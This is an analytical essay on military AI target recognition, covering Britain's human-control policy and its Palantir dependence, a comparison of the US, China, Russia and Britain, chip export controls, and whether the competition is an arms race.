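"Context-appropriate" is the looser phrase. An officer who looks at a picture of one launcher and approves a strike on it is clearly involved. An officer who sends a drone to attack any launcher it finds in a certain wood during the next half hour has chosen the place, time and type of target, but not the specific launcher. Whether this is enough involvement may depend on whether civilians could be in the wood, which is presumably why the ministry avoided a fixed rule.

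In mid-2026 ministers were re-examining the requirement that humans always choose the targets, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Armed forces minister Al Carns told the newspaper there must always be "a human in the loop" but indicated there might be exceptions (reproduced in *Lethal strikes without human approval*, 2026). Another official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop" (Semafor, *Militaries mull the use of AI in war*, 2026). Burnham has since proposed the Manchester Compact, an international agreement on human control of AI.

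*Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, an academic critique from Queen Mary University of London, points out that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. On this view, British commanders can't drop a check just because Russia has. But jamming affects what is feasible, since an operator who has lost the video link can't check the target. The commander can still decide not to launch where the link is likely to fail and civilians are near. Britain will soon need to decide what checks to require when jamming could cut the link, because it plans to have up to 24 armed autonomous drones flying with its Apache helicopters by 2030.

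### Palantir's contracts

Palantir has had a ministry-wide agreement with British defence since 2022. In September 2025 the two sides announced a broader partnership, described in the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and the ministry would seek up to £750 million of work for the company over five years. Both figures are upper limits, announced by a government and a supplier that wanted the deal to look big. Ministers said Palantir's tools would form one element of the web, helping planners combine data and giving commanders faster options for an attack. They also said the technology was already being proven in Ukraine. That may be true of the platform, but Maven's detectors performed poorly there at first.

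At the end of 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a three-year contract worth £240.6 million without a competition. The ministry explained in a public notice, *UK5* (2025), that its data analysis runs on an architecture that only Palantir can license and fully support. Changing supplier, it said, would mean rebuilding that architecture, getting the replacement through security approval and retraining staff, and would disrupt operations already being planned.

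This is the plainest official account of Britain's dependence. But the ministry had a reason to stress that dependence, because one of its legal grounds for awarding the contract without a competition was that switching would be disproportionately difficult.

MPs questioned defence minister Luke Pollard about the contract in a February 2026 debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). Pollard said the data stays in Britain under the ministry's control and that Palantir cannot change anything in the system without the ministry's consent. When two MPs asked what the exit strategy was, he replied that the ministry takes lock-in seriously and keeps all contracts under review, but he did not describe an exit strategy.

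Pollard's assurances address the fear that Palantir might copy the data or secretly switch something off. They help less if the company stops supporting the software, or if the US government orders it to. Britain would still own every image and target list, but its staff would gradually lose the ability to use them.

The public can't check what the contract says about this. Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, reports that the ministry neither published the contract within 90 days nor stated why it was withholding it, as the law required, and later blamed an "admin error". Palantir also led a closed review of how the ministry buys software. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, found that the ministry rejected only one of the review's 35 recommendations outright. The recommendations included less scrutiny of new deals and expanding existing contracts without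 fresh competition, which would suit a company that already has a large contract. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, counts at least £992 million in Palantir contracts across the British government.

Palantir is one of several American suppliers. Google Cloud won a £400 million contract from the ministry in September 2025. Asgard's four-year supplier list has 26 companies, including the American firm Anduril and the German firm Helsing.

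### What Britain gets from its allies

The same dependence gives Britain access to things it couldn't afford alone. Britain planned to spend 2.6% of GDP on defence in 2026–27, according to the IFS's *Initial response to the Defence Investment Plan* (2026), and nuclear weapons and submarines take a large part of the money. Space gets £3.2 billion over four years. The web's budget includes money for tools that use partners' intelligence as well as Britain's own. If an American satellite spots a launcher within range of a British missile, Britain benefits from a satellite network it did not have to buy.

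Common software makes this easier. In 2025 NATO bought its version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that would run a NATO war. NATO said the purchase took six months from when it stated its requirement. The British defence ministry gave compatibility with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies as a reason to stay with the company. So each ally that buys Palantir's software gives the others more reason to keep it.

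AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, also covers AI. In a 2023 trial in southern England, the three countries exchanged recognition models between their drones and retrained some of the models while the drones were flying. They have also worked on common software for sonar data from submarine-hunting aircraft. The pact's signature technology project is now weapons and sensors for underwater drones. Sharing is especially valuable underwater because recordings are scarce. By pooling theirs, the three navies can train a detector on more submarines, in more places, than Britain could with its own recordings and £20 million.

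The relationship grew closer in September 2026, when Burnham announced a new AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that worries about a "kill switch" are circulating in Westminster and that some policymakers consider the United States an untrustworthy ally. The United States has used such leverage before, when it paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week during the war in March 2025.

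In a NATO war with the United States fully engaged, dependence would do Britain little harm, and access to American systems would help it a great deal. Dependence would be a serious weakness if Britain wanted to fight a war that Washington did not, or if Washington made its help conditional on British policy. The software Britain buys will not determine which case is more likely. Britain could prepare for the second case more cheaply by practising with the American feeds switched off than by replacing every American system.

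Britain has found one partial alternative to relying on the United States. In August 2026 it became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its own models on battlefield data. Ukraine's images show Russian equipment in the kind of terrain where British troops would probably fight, but they will be little help against submarines.

Britain could therefore make recognition models for itself more easily than the other parts, since good network designs are public and it now has a source of images. The software that combines and shares the results would be much harder to replace, as would the American satellites. Palantir's contract ends in March 2029, before the web is due to reach full capability, so ministers will have to renew it or start replacing what the company supplies.

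## Who is ahead?

The United States is probably ahead in military pattern recognition overall, because it has connected its detectors to planning and strikes across a very large force and has used the combined system in a war. China can make far more drones, though, and Russia has more recent practice at using recognition software against an enemy that uses jamming. Britain has strong researchers but depends on American suppliers.

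Which country is ahead depends on the measure. The United States has by far the most computing power, while China could almost certainly replace ten thousand lost drones faster than anyone else. Outsiders cannot say whose software is best at distinguishing a tank from a lorry, because the four countries have never published results from a common test.

### What American intelligence says

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is the nearest thing to an official ranking. ODNI, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, says the United States leads in AI innovation, including the design of advanced chips. It calls China the most capable competitor and says China aims to take over as the global AI leader by 2030. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the agencies increasingly treat AI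 as a strategic matter as well as a technical one.

These judgements concern AI in general, and ODNI does not rank armed forces by their use of it. It says that combatants in recent wars have used AI to influence targeting, but it does not say whose software worked best. When it describes the PLA's progress as "steady but uneven", it is referring to all the capabilities China might use to seize Taiwan and hold off the United States. Its account of Russia covers missiles, submarines and anti-satellite weapons but does not assess Russian AI. It does not assess Britain because the survey covers threats and Britain is an ally.

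ODNI expects drones, commercial satellite images and AI to make real-time surveillance and targeting available to many militaries. If that is right, the ability to find targets will soon be common, and being ahead will mean finding, checking and striking more of them than the enemy can.

The Pentagon's 2025 report on China is no more specific about who leads. According to the report, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), Chinese developers narrowed the gap with the leading American models during 2024, but this finding is about language models, not systems that detect launchers in radar images.

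### The four countries on seven measures

The confidence levels in the table describe the evidence. "High" means different kinds of evidence agree or the fact is a published plan. "Medium" means good but incomplete evidence, and "low" means a single claim or an inference. A blank cell means usable public evidence is lacking, not a low score.

| Measure | United States | China | Russia | Britain |
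|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models and computing power | Best models, about 75% of AI computing power (high) | Some months behind in models, about 15% of computing power (medium) | Adapts foreign models, has little computing power (medium) | Strong research, relies on American cloud companies (medium) |
| Money for military AI | $58.5 billion requested for AI-enabled command and control in 2027 (high) | | | £1.8 billion planned for the targeting web over four years (high) |
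| Fielded systems | Maven in every combatant command and used in war (high) | Automated detection from satellites, perhaps partly fielded (low) | Trackers on mass-produced drones, a few types that choose targets (medium) | First versions tried in exercises (medium) |
| Relevant combat data | Plenty, mostly from wars on land against weaker enemies (medium) | Almost none (high) | Plenty, from a current war on land (high) | Little of its own, but access to Ukraine's (medium) |
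| Measured accuracy | About 60% of objects identified in tests reported in 2024 (low) | | | |
| Mass production of drones | Well behind China (medium) | Clear leader (high) | Thousands a month (medium) | Plans to buy more cheap drones (low) |
| Use by ordinary units | More than 100,000 Maven users, many of them doing other work (medium) | | Artillery targeting app fairly widespread by 2025 (medium) | Trials with selected units (medium) |

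The computing figures come from Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, which an Austrian institute produced in cooperation with the country's defence ministry. They measure clusters of AI chips. Private companies owned about 80% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. Armed forces can't simply use that private capacity, so the national lead in computing is larger than the military one. This limited access is one reason the Pentagon wants secure data centres of its own.

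The American lead in models is also less useful here than it looks. At a congressional hearing described in AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute put China's most advanced AI about seven months behind America's. That gap may matter for the language models that sort through thousands of detections, but it matters much less for the detectors, which depend mainly on labelled pictures of the right targets.

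The table gives no spending figure for China because its published contract notices clearly don't cover the whole budget. China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi Jinping's first full year as party leader, according to the Pentagon report as reproduced by Small Wars Journal, but that figure doesn't show how much goes to AI.

An engineer would look first at the accuracy row, which is almost empty. Even the American figure comes only from a press report, and the tests it describes were run before the latest rounds of retraining.

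Reducing such a table to a single score for each country would be misleading, because the ranking can depend on the weights, which are a matter of opinion. Suppose country A scores 10 for computing and 3 for drone production, while country B scores 5 and 9. With equal weights, B leads by 7 to 6.5. If computing counts for 60%, A leads by 7.2 to 6.6.

Averages also hide bottlenecks. One force might find 90% of the targets but strike only 10% of those it finds, while another finds 50% and strikes 50% of those. Both average 50% across the two steps, but the first strikes 9% of all the targets and the second strikes 25%. An index that gives extra weight to a country's best step can rank the weaker force first.

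### How solid is the American lead?

The main evidence for an American lead is in the third and seventh rows of the table. No other country is known to have run a recognition and targeting platform on Maven's scale, and the war with Iran tested Maven in a way that no exercise could. Chinese academics also concede that China is behind. Analysts told Defense News that China is choosing where to apply military AI and does not expect to catch up soon.

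Scharre (2026), a well-known writer on military AI, thinks this lead will matter little. The United States once had stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons when its rivals did not, but Scharre argues that drones and AI spread too easily to give it a comparable advantage. The essay, *Losing the War of the Future* in Foreign Affairs, opens with the Iran war, in which Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region despite heavy American bombing, destroying or damaging at least eight American aircraft.

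Those numbers are better evidence of what a lead is worth than of who has it. A force can be very good at finding targets and still miss some launchers, or run short of interceptors against cheap drones. Long-range attack drones can also fly to fixed coordinates without recognising anything, so Iran's 4,400 launches aren't evidence that its software was good. In the same issue of Foreign Affairs, *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026), Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, called China's military edge a mirage and panic about it counterproductive.

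A more specific doubt is how fast the United States can put new software into use. Steckler's study of autonomous drones for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) examines eight bottlenecks: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. Ruzic similarly argues that American purchasing cannot keep up with how fast China and Russia adapt. Maven is a partial counterexample because its developers updated it quickly, but it is one platform with powerful sponsors, and the drone programmes have struggled much more.

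The United States therefore has a strong claim to lead in using recognition software at headquarters, but its claim to lead in putting that software on drones is weak.

### Can China win by making more?

China may lead in drone swarms, but there is little public evidence that it does. The main evidence is the 200-drone test shown on Chinese state television and the opinion of one analyst in Taiwan. *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, in The New York Times, is sometimes cited as well. It reports that after China paraded drones designed to fly alongside fighter jets in September 2025, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind. They may well be right, but a large aircraft that accompanies a pilot is different from a swarm of small ones, and neither comparison measures pattern recognition.

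China's advantage in production is much better established. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) describes China as dominating a global drone industry on which Western countries depend. ODNI expects China to try to preserve American dependence on Chinese drones while reducing its own dependence on American chips and AI. torre.news' *US losing AI drone race to Russia and China* quotes the New York Times' judgement that China can make autonomous weapons at a scale the Pentagon cannot match. The PLA also benefits directly from China's civilian industry. McFaul and Bresnick have reviewed purchasing documents in which it sought drones from DJI, the Chinese consumer brand, and robot dogs from Unitree.

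Using more drones can partly make up for poor recognition. If each drone has a 30% chance of finding and hitting a target, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. That is slightly better than one drone with a 60% chance, and three crude drones may cost less than one good one.

But the calculation assumes that the drones fail independently, and drones with the same software usually don't. If the detector has never been trained on a vehicle under snow, all three will probably miss it. Sending more drones also leads to more mistaken attacks. And small drones have short ranges, so China's factories would help most on and around Taiwan and much less against a carrier a thousand kilometres away.

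### What Russian experience and British research are worth

Russia is gaining experience in Ukraine that an army cannot get from peacetime testing. ODNI says that both sides now devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks. The New York Times article also reports a belief that Russia is ahead in building factories for advanced drones, which it can then refine in battle.

But Russia isn't alone in having access to this experience. According to Späth, Ukraine's defence ministry has given more than 100 allied companies access to over two million hours of combat drone footage for training AI. Much of it shows Russian equipment, so a Western company with no combat experience can now train a detector on Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields. The company still won't have experience of repairing a drone's software between attacks, which is probably the part of Russia's advantage that will last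 longest.

Russian drones contain American and Chinese parts, which supports the other half of the usual judgement, that Russia's technology base is weak. ODNI expects Russia to withstand sanctions but become more dependent on China. Russia's position is therefore fragile, because its supply of drones depends less on Western sanctions than on whether China lets the parts through.

The evidence that Britain is dependent is stronger than the evidence that it is capable. Contracts document the dependence, while the evidence of capability comes from exercises and research talent. Späth counts Google DeepMind in London among the densest concentrations of such talent anywhere, but DeepMind belongs to an American company, and the presence of AI researchers in London doesn't mean the British Army has a working detector. Britain could probably build good recognition software if it decided to, but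 there is no public evidence that it has done so at scale.

### Is "race" the right word?

At the same hearing where Mahmood gave the seven-month estimate, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher". Späth argues that for most countries AI has no single track or finishing line, because it depends on a "stack" of separate layers: chips, data centres, models and data, and skilled people. Different countries control different layers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes an estimated 92% of the most advanced chips, using machines that come almost entirely from one Dutch firm, and China refines about 90% of the rare earths that electronics need. On this view, only the United States and China could hope to secure every layer, so Britain has to choose which kinds of dependence to accept.

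Späth still sees the United States and China as being in a race that the first to build the best models will win. But he also reports that freely available models now catch up with the leading ones within three to six months, which makes it doubtful that being first would decide the race. The two countries may also have different goals. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through many industries rather than to build a general intelligence that matches people's. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) predicts that the two leading countries will find it harder to dominate, as worried governments look for alternatives to foreign suppliers even when the alternatives perform less well.

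The idea of a race fits pattern recognition worst of all, because no country can finish first. A detector that finds 60% of launchers this month may find 20% next month because the enemy has bought better camouflage nets. As in a race, relative position does matter, because a mediocre detector is enough against an enemy who hides badly. Asking who could find what, in which war, is more useful than asking who is winning. Recent images from Ukraine, for instance, would help a great deal in a land war in eastern Europe but little in a war around Taiwan.

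### Do drones need advanced chips?

Governments have fought hardest over chips, and the PLA wants American ones. A CSET study from about 2022 found 97 AI chips in PLA purchase records, nearly all of them American designs. McFaul and Bresnick have since found hundreds of PLA requests for such hardware made between 2023 and 2026. The laboratory that wanted to model how objects appear to radar and heat sensors asked for sixteen H100s, powerful Nvidia data-centre chips that the United States bars China from buying. Another unit wanted ten million core-hours on a supercomputer and required that the supplier could provide older Nvidia chips.

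WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific chip. The A100, which the United States banned from sale to China in October 2022, appears in 177, and the H100 in 58. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a computing cluster at the National University of Defense Technology. Researchers there also work on recognising targets in radar images, but WireScreen doesn't say the cluster is for that work. Military purchases of these chips are weak evidence of work on target recognition, because the chips have other uses. One unit in the records wanted A100-class servers that could run a password-cracking program.

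In Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*, Nvidia replies that advanced AI systems use at least a hundred thousand chips and that the PLA's documents show a minuscule number. That is a fair answer to the worry that the PLA will train its own rival to the best language models, but a poor one for pattern recognition, which needs far fewer chips.

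A small version of YOLOv5, the free detector reportedly found on Russia's V2U, performs about 16.5 billion operations on each picture, or about 0.4 trillion a second at 25 pictures a second. Nvidia rates its most powerful Jetson Orin module at 275 trillion operations a second. Real software never reaches the advertised speed, but the module would still have far more computing power than the detector needs. Training takes more computing. Training YOLOv5 took between one and eight days on a single V100, a chip from 2017, depending on the size of the model. A laboratory with sixteen H100s would therefore be short of labelled pictures, not computing power.

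Other parts of the system depend more on advanced chips, including large language models, simulations that generate artificial training images, and software that searches a whole country's satellite pictures every day. Cutting off China's supply would therefore delay a Chinese equivalent of the full Maven platform more than it would delay a drone that recognises tanks.

### How restricted chips still reach China

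The restrictions have been hard to enforce. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages of supply, which suggests that they raise the cost, but buyers adapted by using shell companies and by putting American chips inside Chinese-branded servers. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced three routes:

| Route | What C4ADS found |
|---|---|
| Direct purchases by Chinese universities and institutes, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million |
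| Shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million |
| A Singapore company, Megaspeed, whose owners may have ties to China | $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports, 2022 to 2025 |

The last figure is much larger than the others, but it is the company's total imports, and C4ADS does not claim that all of those chips went to China. The first two figures are almost certainly too low, because smugglers usually don't report their shipments accurately.

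The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports this year. In January the Commerce Department began to consider exports of the H200, a newer Nvidia chip, case by case instead of presuming refusal, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. In November it targeted rented computing with a new rule. A Chinese company that can't import chips can use them over the internet in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get round the existing restrictions.

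The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face possible restrictions later. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with exceptions for American-owned customers.

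"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. That would constrain a company training a large language model, but a PLA supplier could retrain a ship detector while staying far below the limit. The rule also does little about chips already in China, where WireScreen found a PLA logistics force renting time on a commercial company's machines. The rule may help preserve the American lead in models and computing, but it is unlikely to keep recognition software off Chinese drones.

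### Patents, papers, benchmarks and parades

Patent counts are nearly useless as evidence of who is ahead. A patent's owner need not have built a working product. Governments can also keep patent applications secret when publication might harm national security, so the most important military inventions may be missing from the count.

Published papers are also weak evidence of who is ahead. China dominates open radar data sets, but this may only be because American and British researchers do this work in secret. If anything, publishing a lot about recognising aircraft and ships shows a country's rivals which methods it knows.

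Benchmarks at least measure performance, but a high score may have little to do with how well a system would work in war, as Shaya's experiment with the blanked-out vehicles showed. Most arguments about the AI race cite benchmarks for language models, which don't test detection in radar or sonar data.

A parade is even weaker evidence, because the audience sees only the outside of the machines. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes the uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft that China presented as the core of its future force at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Spectators could not tell whether a drone had an excellent detector or no computer at all. A parade can show that a country has built a few airframes and wants others to think about them.

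### Who gains from overstating the lead?

Almost everyone who comments on the balance has a reason to overstate one side's strength. A government that wants to deter an attack benefits from looking strong, while contractors and officials who want bigger budgets benefit when a rival looks strong. The Pentagon makes both kinds of claim, depending on the audience. In its AI strategy of January 2026, it says no other military can match its combat data, while its officials have told reporters that China's combat drones are ahead. These claims don't contradict each other, since one is about data and the other about drones, but each suits the Pentagon's purpose in making it.

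The argument over chips has the same problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, and Nvidia wants to sell them in China. McFaul and Bresnick favour restrictions on such sales, and published their evidence just before a House committee considered bills to impose them. WireScreen sells the kind of corporate data its report is based on. These interests don't make the documents false, and McFaul and Bresnick say they can't tell how widely the PLA uses American chips. But the two sides give readers very different ideas of how much the PLA depends on foreign technology.

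Intelligence assessments can also reflect political interests. ODNI promises "independent, and unvarnished intelligence" in a document that also credits President Trump by name with sealing the Mexican border. Its judgements on AI may be sound, but they come from a government that wants to be seen as the leader and is asking for money to stay ahead.

Admissions of weakness deserve more trust than boasts or warnings. The Russian scholars had little to gain by writing that their forces lagged behind Ukraine's, and the same is true of the Chinese academics who conceded an American lead. But people may also admit weakness to get funding. For example, the British brigadier who warned that the forces' network was vulnerable was in charge of the strategy for fixing it.

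The drones recovered in Ukraine are strong evidence about Russia because hardware is harder to misrepresent than official claims. Nobody has publicly taken apart a Chinese drone after a battle, so outside estimates of what its software can do could be far too high or far too low.

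## Are these countries in an arms race?

The United States and China are building up military AI partly in response to each other, so their competition is an arms race in the everyday sense. It is less clear whether it meets scholars' stricter definitions. Russia's build-up is mainly a response to its war with Ukraine. Britain is preparing for a possible war with Russia, and buys much of its software from the United States, its ally.

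Why these countries buy recognition software matters more than whether their competition is called an arms race. If each country buys it because its rival does, restraint on one side could slow both, but if a country buys it because companies lobby for it or because drones have become cheap, a rival's restraint will make little difference.

### When one side's defence looks like a threat

In what political scientists call a "security dilemma", steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond. Taiwan is a good example. Admiral Sam Paparo, as commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, has spoken of filling the air and sea around the island with autonomous craft. Manson told The Wire China that the plan, known as Hellscape, is meant to hold off an invasion and give Paparo an extra month.

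American planners would see these craft as a way to protect Taiwan, but Chinese planners, who regard Taiwan as part of China, would see craft that could sink Chinese ships near China's own coast. That would give China a reason to buy better sensors to find the craft, and the United States a reason to buy more craft to replace the ones China could then find.

Recognition software makes this dilemma worse in two ways. A detector that finds warships is as useful for attacking a fleet as for repelling one, so buying it reveals little about the buyer's intentions. The software is also hard to observe. Horowitz (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that a country can watch a rival build an aircraft carrier but can't easily measure the rival's progress in AI, so it tends to assume the worst.

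An arms build-up can be a spiral or a case of deterrence. In a spiral, both governments mainly want to be safe, and each arms because it fears the other. If one held back, the other could relax. In deterrence, one government wants something enough to fight for it, and the other arms to convince it that fighting would fail. If the second government held back, it could invite an attack.

A country may buy the same weapons whether it plans to attack or fears being attacked, and the Taiwan dispute probably involves both motives. China has said it will take the island by force if necessary, so the danger American planners see is real. But Chinese leaders may also sincerely fear American forces so close to their coast. The best test would be for one side to hold back and see how the other reacted, but neither government seems eager to try it.

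A country can benefit from making a rival less secure. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that arming is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in response. Arming becomes a problem when the response cancels the gain or leaves both sides worse off. Scharre gives the example of poison gas, which Germany developed in the First World War partly because it feared French work on it. Both armies suffered more, and neither gained a significant advantage.

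### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described this kind of spiral with two equations. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of arms that two countries have, and *x′* and *y′* the rates at which those amounts change:

*x′* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

*y′* = *ax* − *my* + *g*

The term *ay* represents the first country's reaction to its rival's arms. The term *mx* represents how much the cost of the country's own arms slows its buildup, an effect that grows as it acquires more. The constant *g* represents a standing grievance, which would make the country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

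If *m* = 1, *g* = 10 and *a* = 0.5, both countries settle at 20 units of arms. At that level, the reaction to the rival adds 10, the grievance adds 10, and cost takes away 20, so neither country's level changes. In general, two identical countries settle at *g*/(*m* − *a*), as long as *a* is smaller than *m*.

If *a* = 1.2, both countries' arms levels grow without limit, because an extra unit of arms on both sides raises the pressure on each country by 1.2 but the drag by only 1. Starting from nothing, each would have about 86 units after five periods and 320 after ten.

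Changing the other numbers has some less obvious effects:

| Situation | *a* | *m* | *g* | Level at which both settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate reaction to the rival | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Strong reaction to the rival | 1.2 | 1 | 10 | None, growth without limit |
| No reaction, same grievance | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| No reaction, twice the standing pressure | 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate reaction, cheaper arms | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 100 |
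| Moderate reaction, much cheaper arms | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | None, growth without limit |

Two countries that react moderately to each other each end up with 20 units of arms, and so do two that ignore each other but face twice the standing pressure to arm. That pressure could come from a grievance or equally from companies and officials at home. An outsider who sees only the final level therefore can't tell whether the countries are reacting to each other. If one country disarmed completely, a rival that had been reacting to it would cut its arms from 20 units to 10, while a rival that had been ignoring it would stay at 20.

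The model measures arms with a single number, so it counts an attack drone and the interceptor that shoots it down the same way. It assumes leaders never look ahead, negotiate or run out of money, and it doesn't address whether an arms race leads to war. The values in the table are invented, and secrecy would make the real ones very hard to estimate for military AI.

It also assumes that each side knows what the other has, which is a particularly bad assumption for software. Suppose each country believes that its rival has 50% more than it really does. A reaction of 0.5 then works like one of 0.75, and both countries settle at an arms level of 40 instead of 20, the same increase that doubling the grievance would cause.

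### The case against calling it an arms race

Horowitz and Scharre both object that AI is not a weapon. Horowitz compares it to electricity or the combustion engine, a general-purpose technology that can improve many other things. He expected competition in it to involve many countries and companies, as competition in steel and chemicals did in the late nineteenth century. More recently, in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he called AI "a general purpose technology, not a specific widget".

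The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, argues that the "arms race" metaphor distracts countries from the economic benefits of AI. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that profit drives most AI innovation and that the leading companies aren't building weapons.

This is a good objection to calling all competition in AI an arms race, since a better chatbot or a cheaper way to design drugs isn't a weapon. It is weaker for military pattern recognition. Steel also had thousands of civilian uses before 1914, but Britain and Germany turned some of it into battleships, and historians call the result a naval arms race. A detector trained on Chinese destroyers and connected to a missile is more like a battleship than like steel.

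Scharre's other objection is about spending. He uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which an arms race requires two or more countries to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of pressure from each other rather than domestic forces. The countries must also be roughly comparable in strength and shape their policies around each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%.

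Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about comparable strength and linked policies, but that military AI did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Scharre's conclusion was right at the time, although Wallace's test is about growth rather than share, and a small budget can grow very fast. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a single year, its whole budget would have grown by only 0.7%.

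In a December 2025 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Scharre repeated that this was "clearly not an arms race". He said AI made up about 1% of Pentagon spending and that the F-35 fighter was the real priority. He preferred to call it an "adoption competition". He argued that it hardly matters whether American companies are a year ahead of Chinese ones if the US military is five or ten years behind the best commercial AI.

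### What the 2027 budget request changes

Four months later the Pentagon published a budget request that makes the argument about money much weaker. It asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had received the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The whole request was $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the current budget.

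The $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and the money for the group would together make up about 7.5% of the request, roughly ten times the share Scharre cited for 2020. But this comparison exaggerates the growth, because the 2020 figure covered only AI research, while the two new sums are broader and may overlap.

The 240-fold increase also presumably includes some spending that other offices covered before. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request "consolidates and expands" the department's oversight and covers all its uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance.

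Much of the money was also uncertain from the start. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that $350 billion of the $1.5 trillion was to come through reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills, and the rest through the normal yearly process. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that most of the autonomous warfare money was in the $350 billion.

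With the $350 billion, American military spending would grow about four times as fast as Wallace's threshold for an arms race. Without it, spending would grow by about 9% before inflation, just below the threshold.

China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since 2013, growing by roughly 6% a year, which is fast but well below 10%. The real budget is probably larger, but it isn't necessarily growing faster. Since Wallace requires abnormal growth on both sides, the United States and China don't clearly meet his definition, even if Congress approves the full budget request.

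One could instead apply the test to a single type of weapon, as people do when discussing the battleships of 1914. American spending on autonomous systems would then almost certainly qualify, but there is no usable Chinese figure to compare it with.

Scharre accepts that "arms race" fits in another sense, the one biologists use for predators and prey. Better camouflage leads to better eyesight, which leads to better camouflage, and neither animal ends up safer. He was thinking mainly of a contest over speed, in which each military automates more decisions to keep up with the other. The description also fits Russia and Ukraine, which have been responding within months to changes in each other's drones and defences.

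### Have the United States and China reacted to each other?

Concern about China helped to create Project Maven. Robert Work, who approved it, told Manson that China had spent ten years studying America's weak points in war and was learning to get round American firepower. American aircraft carriers were becoming vulnerable. Drew Cukor, later Maven's chief, met with a group of defence and intelligence officials, nicknamed the Breakfast Club, to discuss how the United States could keep its technological lead. Work believed that nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons had kept the country ahead, and that AI and autonomy would do so next.

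Work made a similar argument in public before Maven existed, which makes it less likely that he gave the decision a grander purpose in hindsight. In May 2016, eleven months before he approved the programme, he asked an audience how the United States should respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to decide faster, even if they decided badly.

Maven's first work had little to do with China. It analysed drone video from places such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan, because that was where American drones were flying. The Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, was reluctant to use Maven's AI for years. Manson suggests this may have been because the command had its own contractors and programmes. So senior officials probably wanted military AI because of the rivalry with China, but built it first for the wars the United States was already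 fighting.

The PLA's requests for software to find ships, submarines and satellites are clearly aimed at American strengths, but they are weaker evidence that China is reacting to American AI. American carriers and submarines were a problem for the PLA long before Maven, and it would want to find them even if the United States had no AI. In Richardson's terms, China is reacting to all of America's arms, and AI is one of the things it buys in response.

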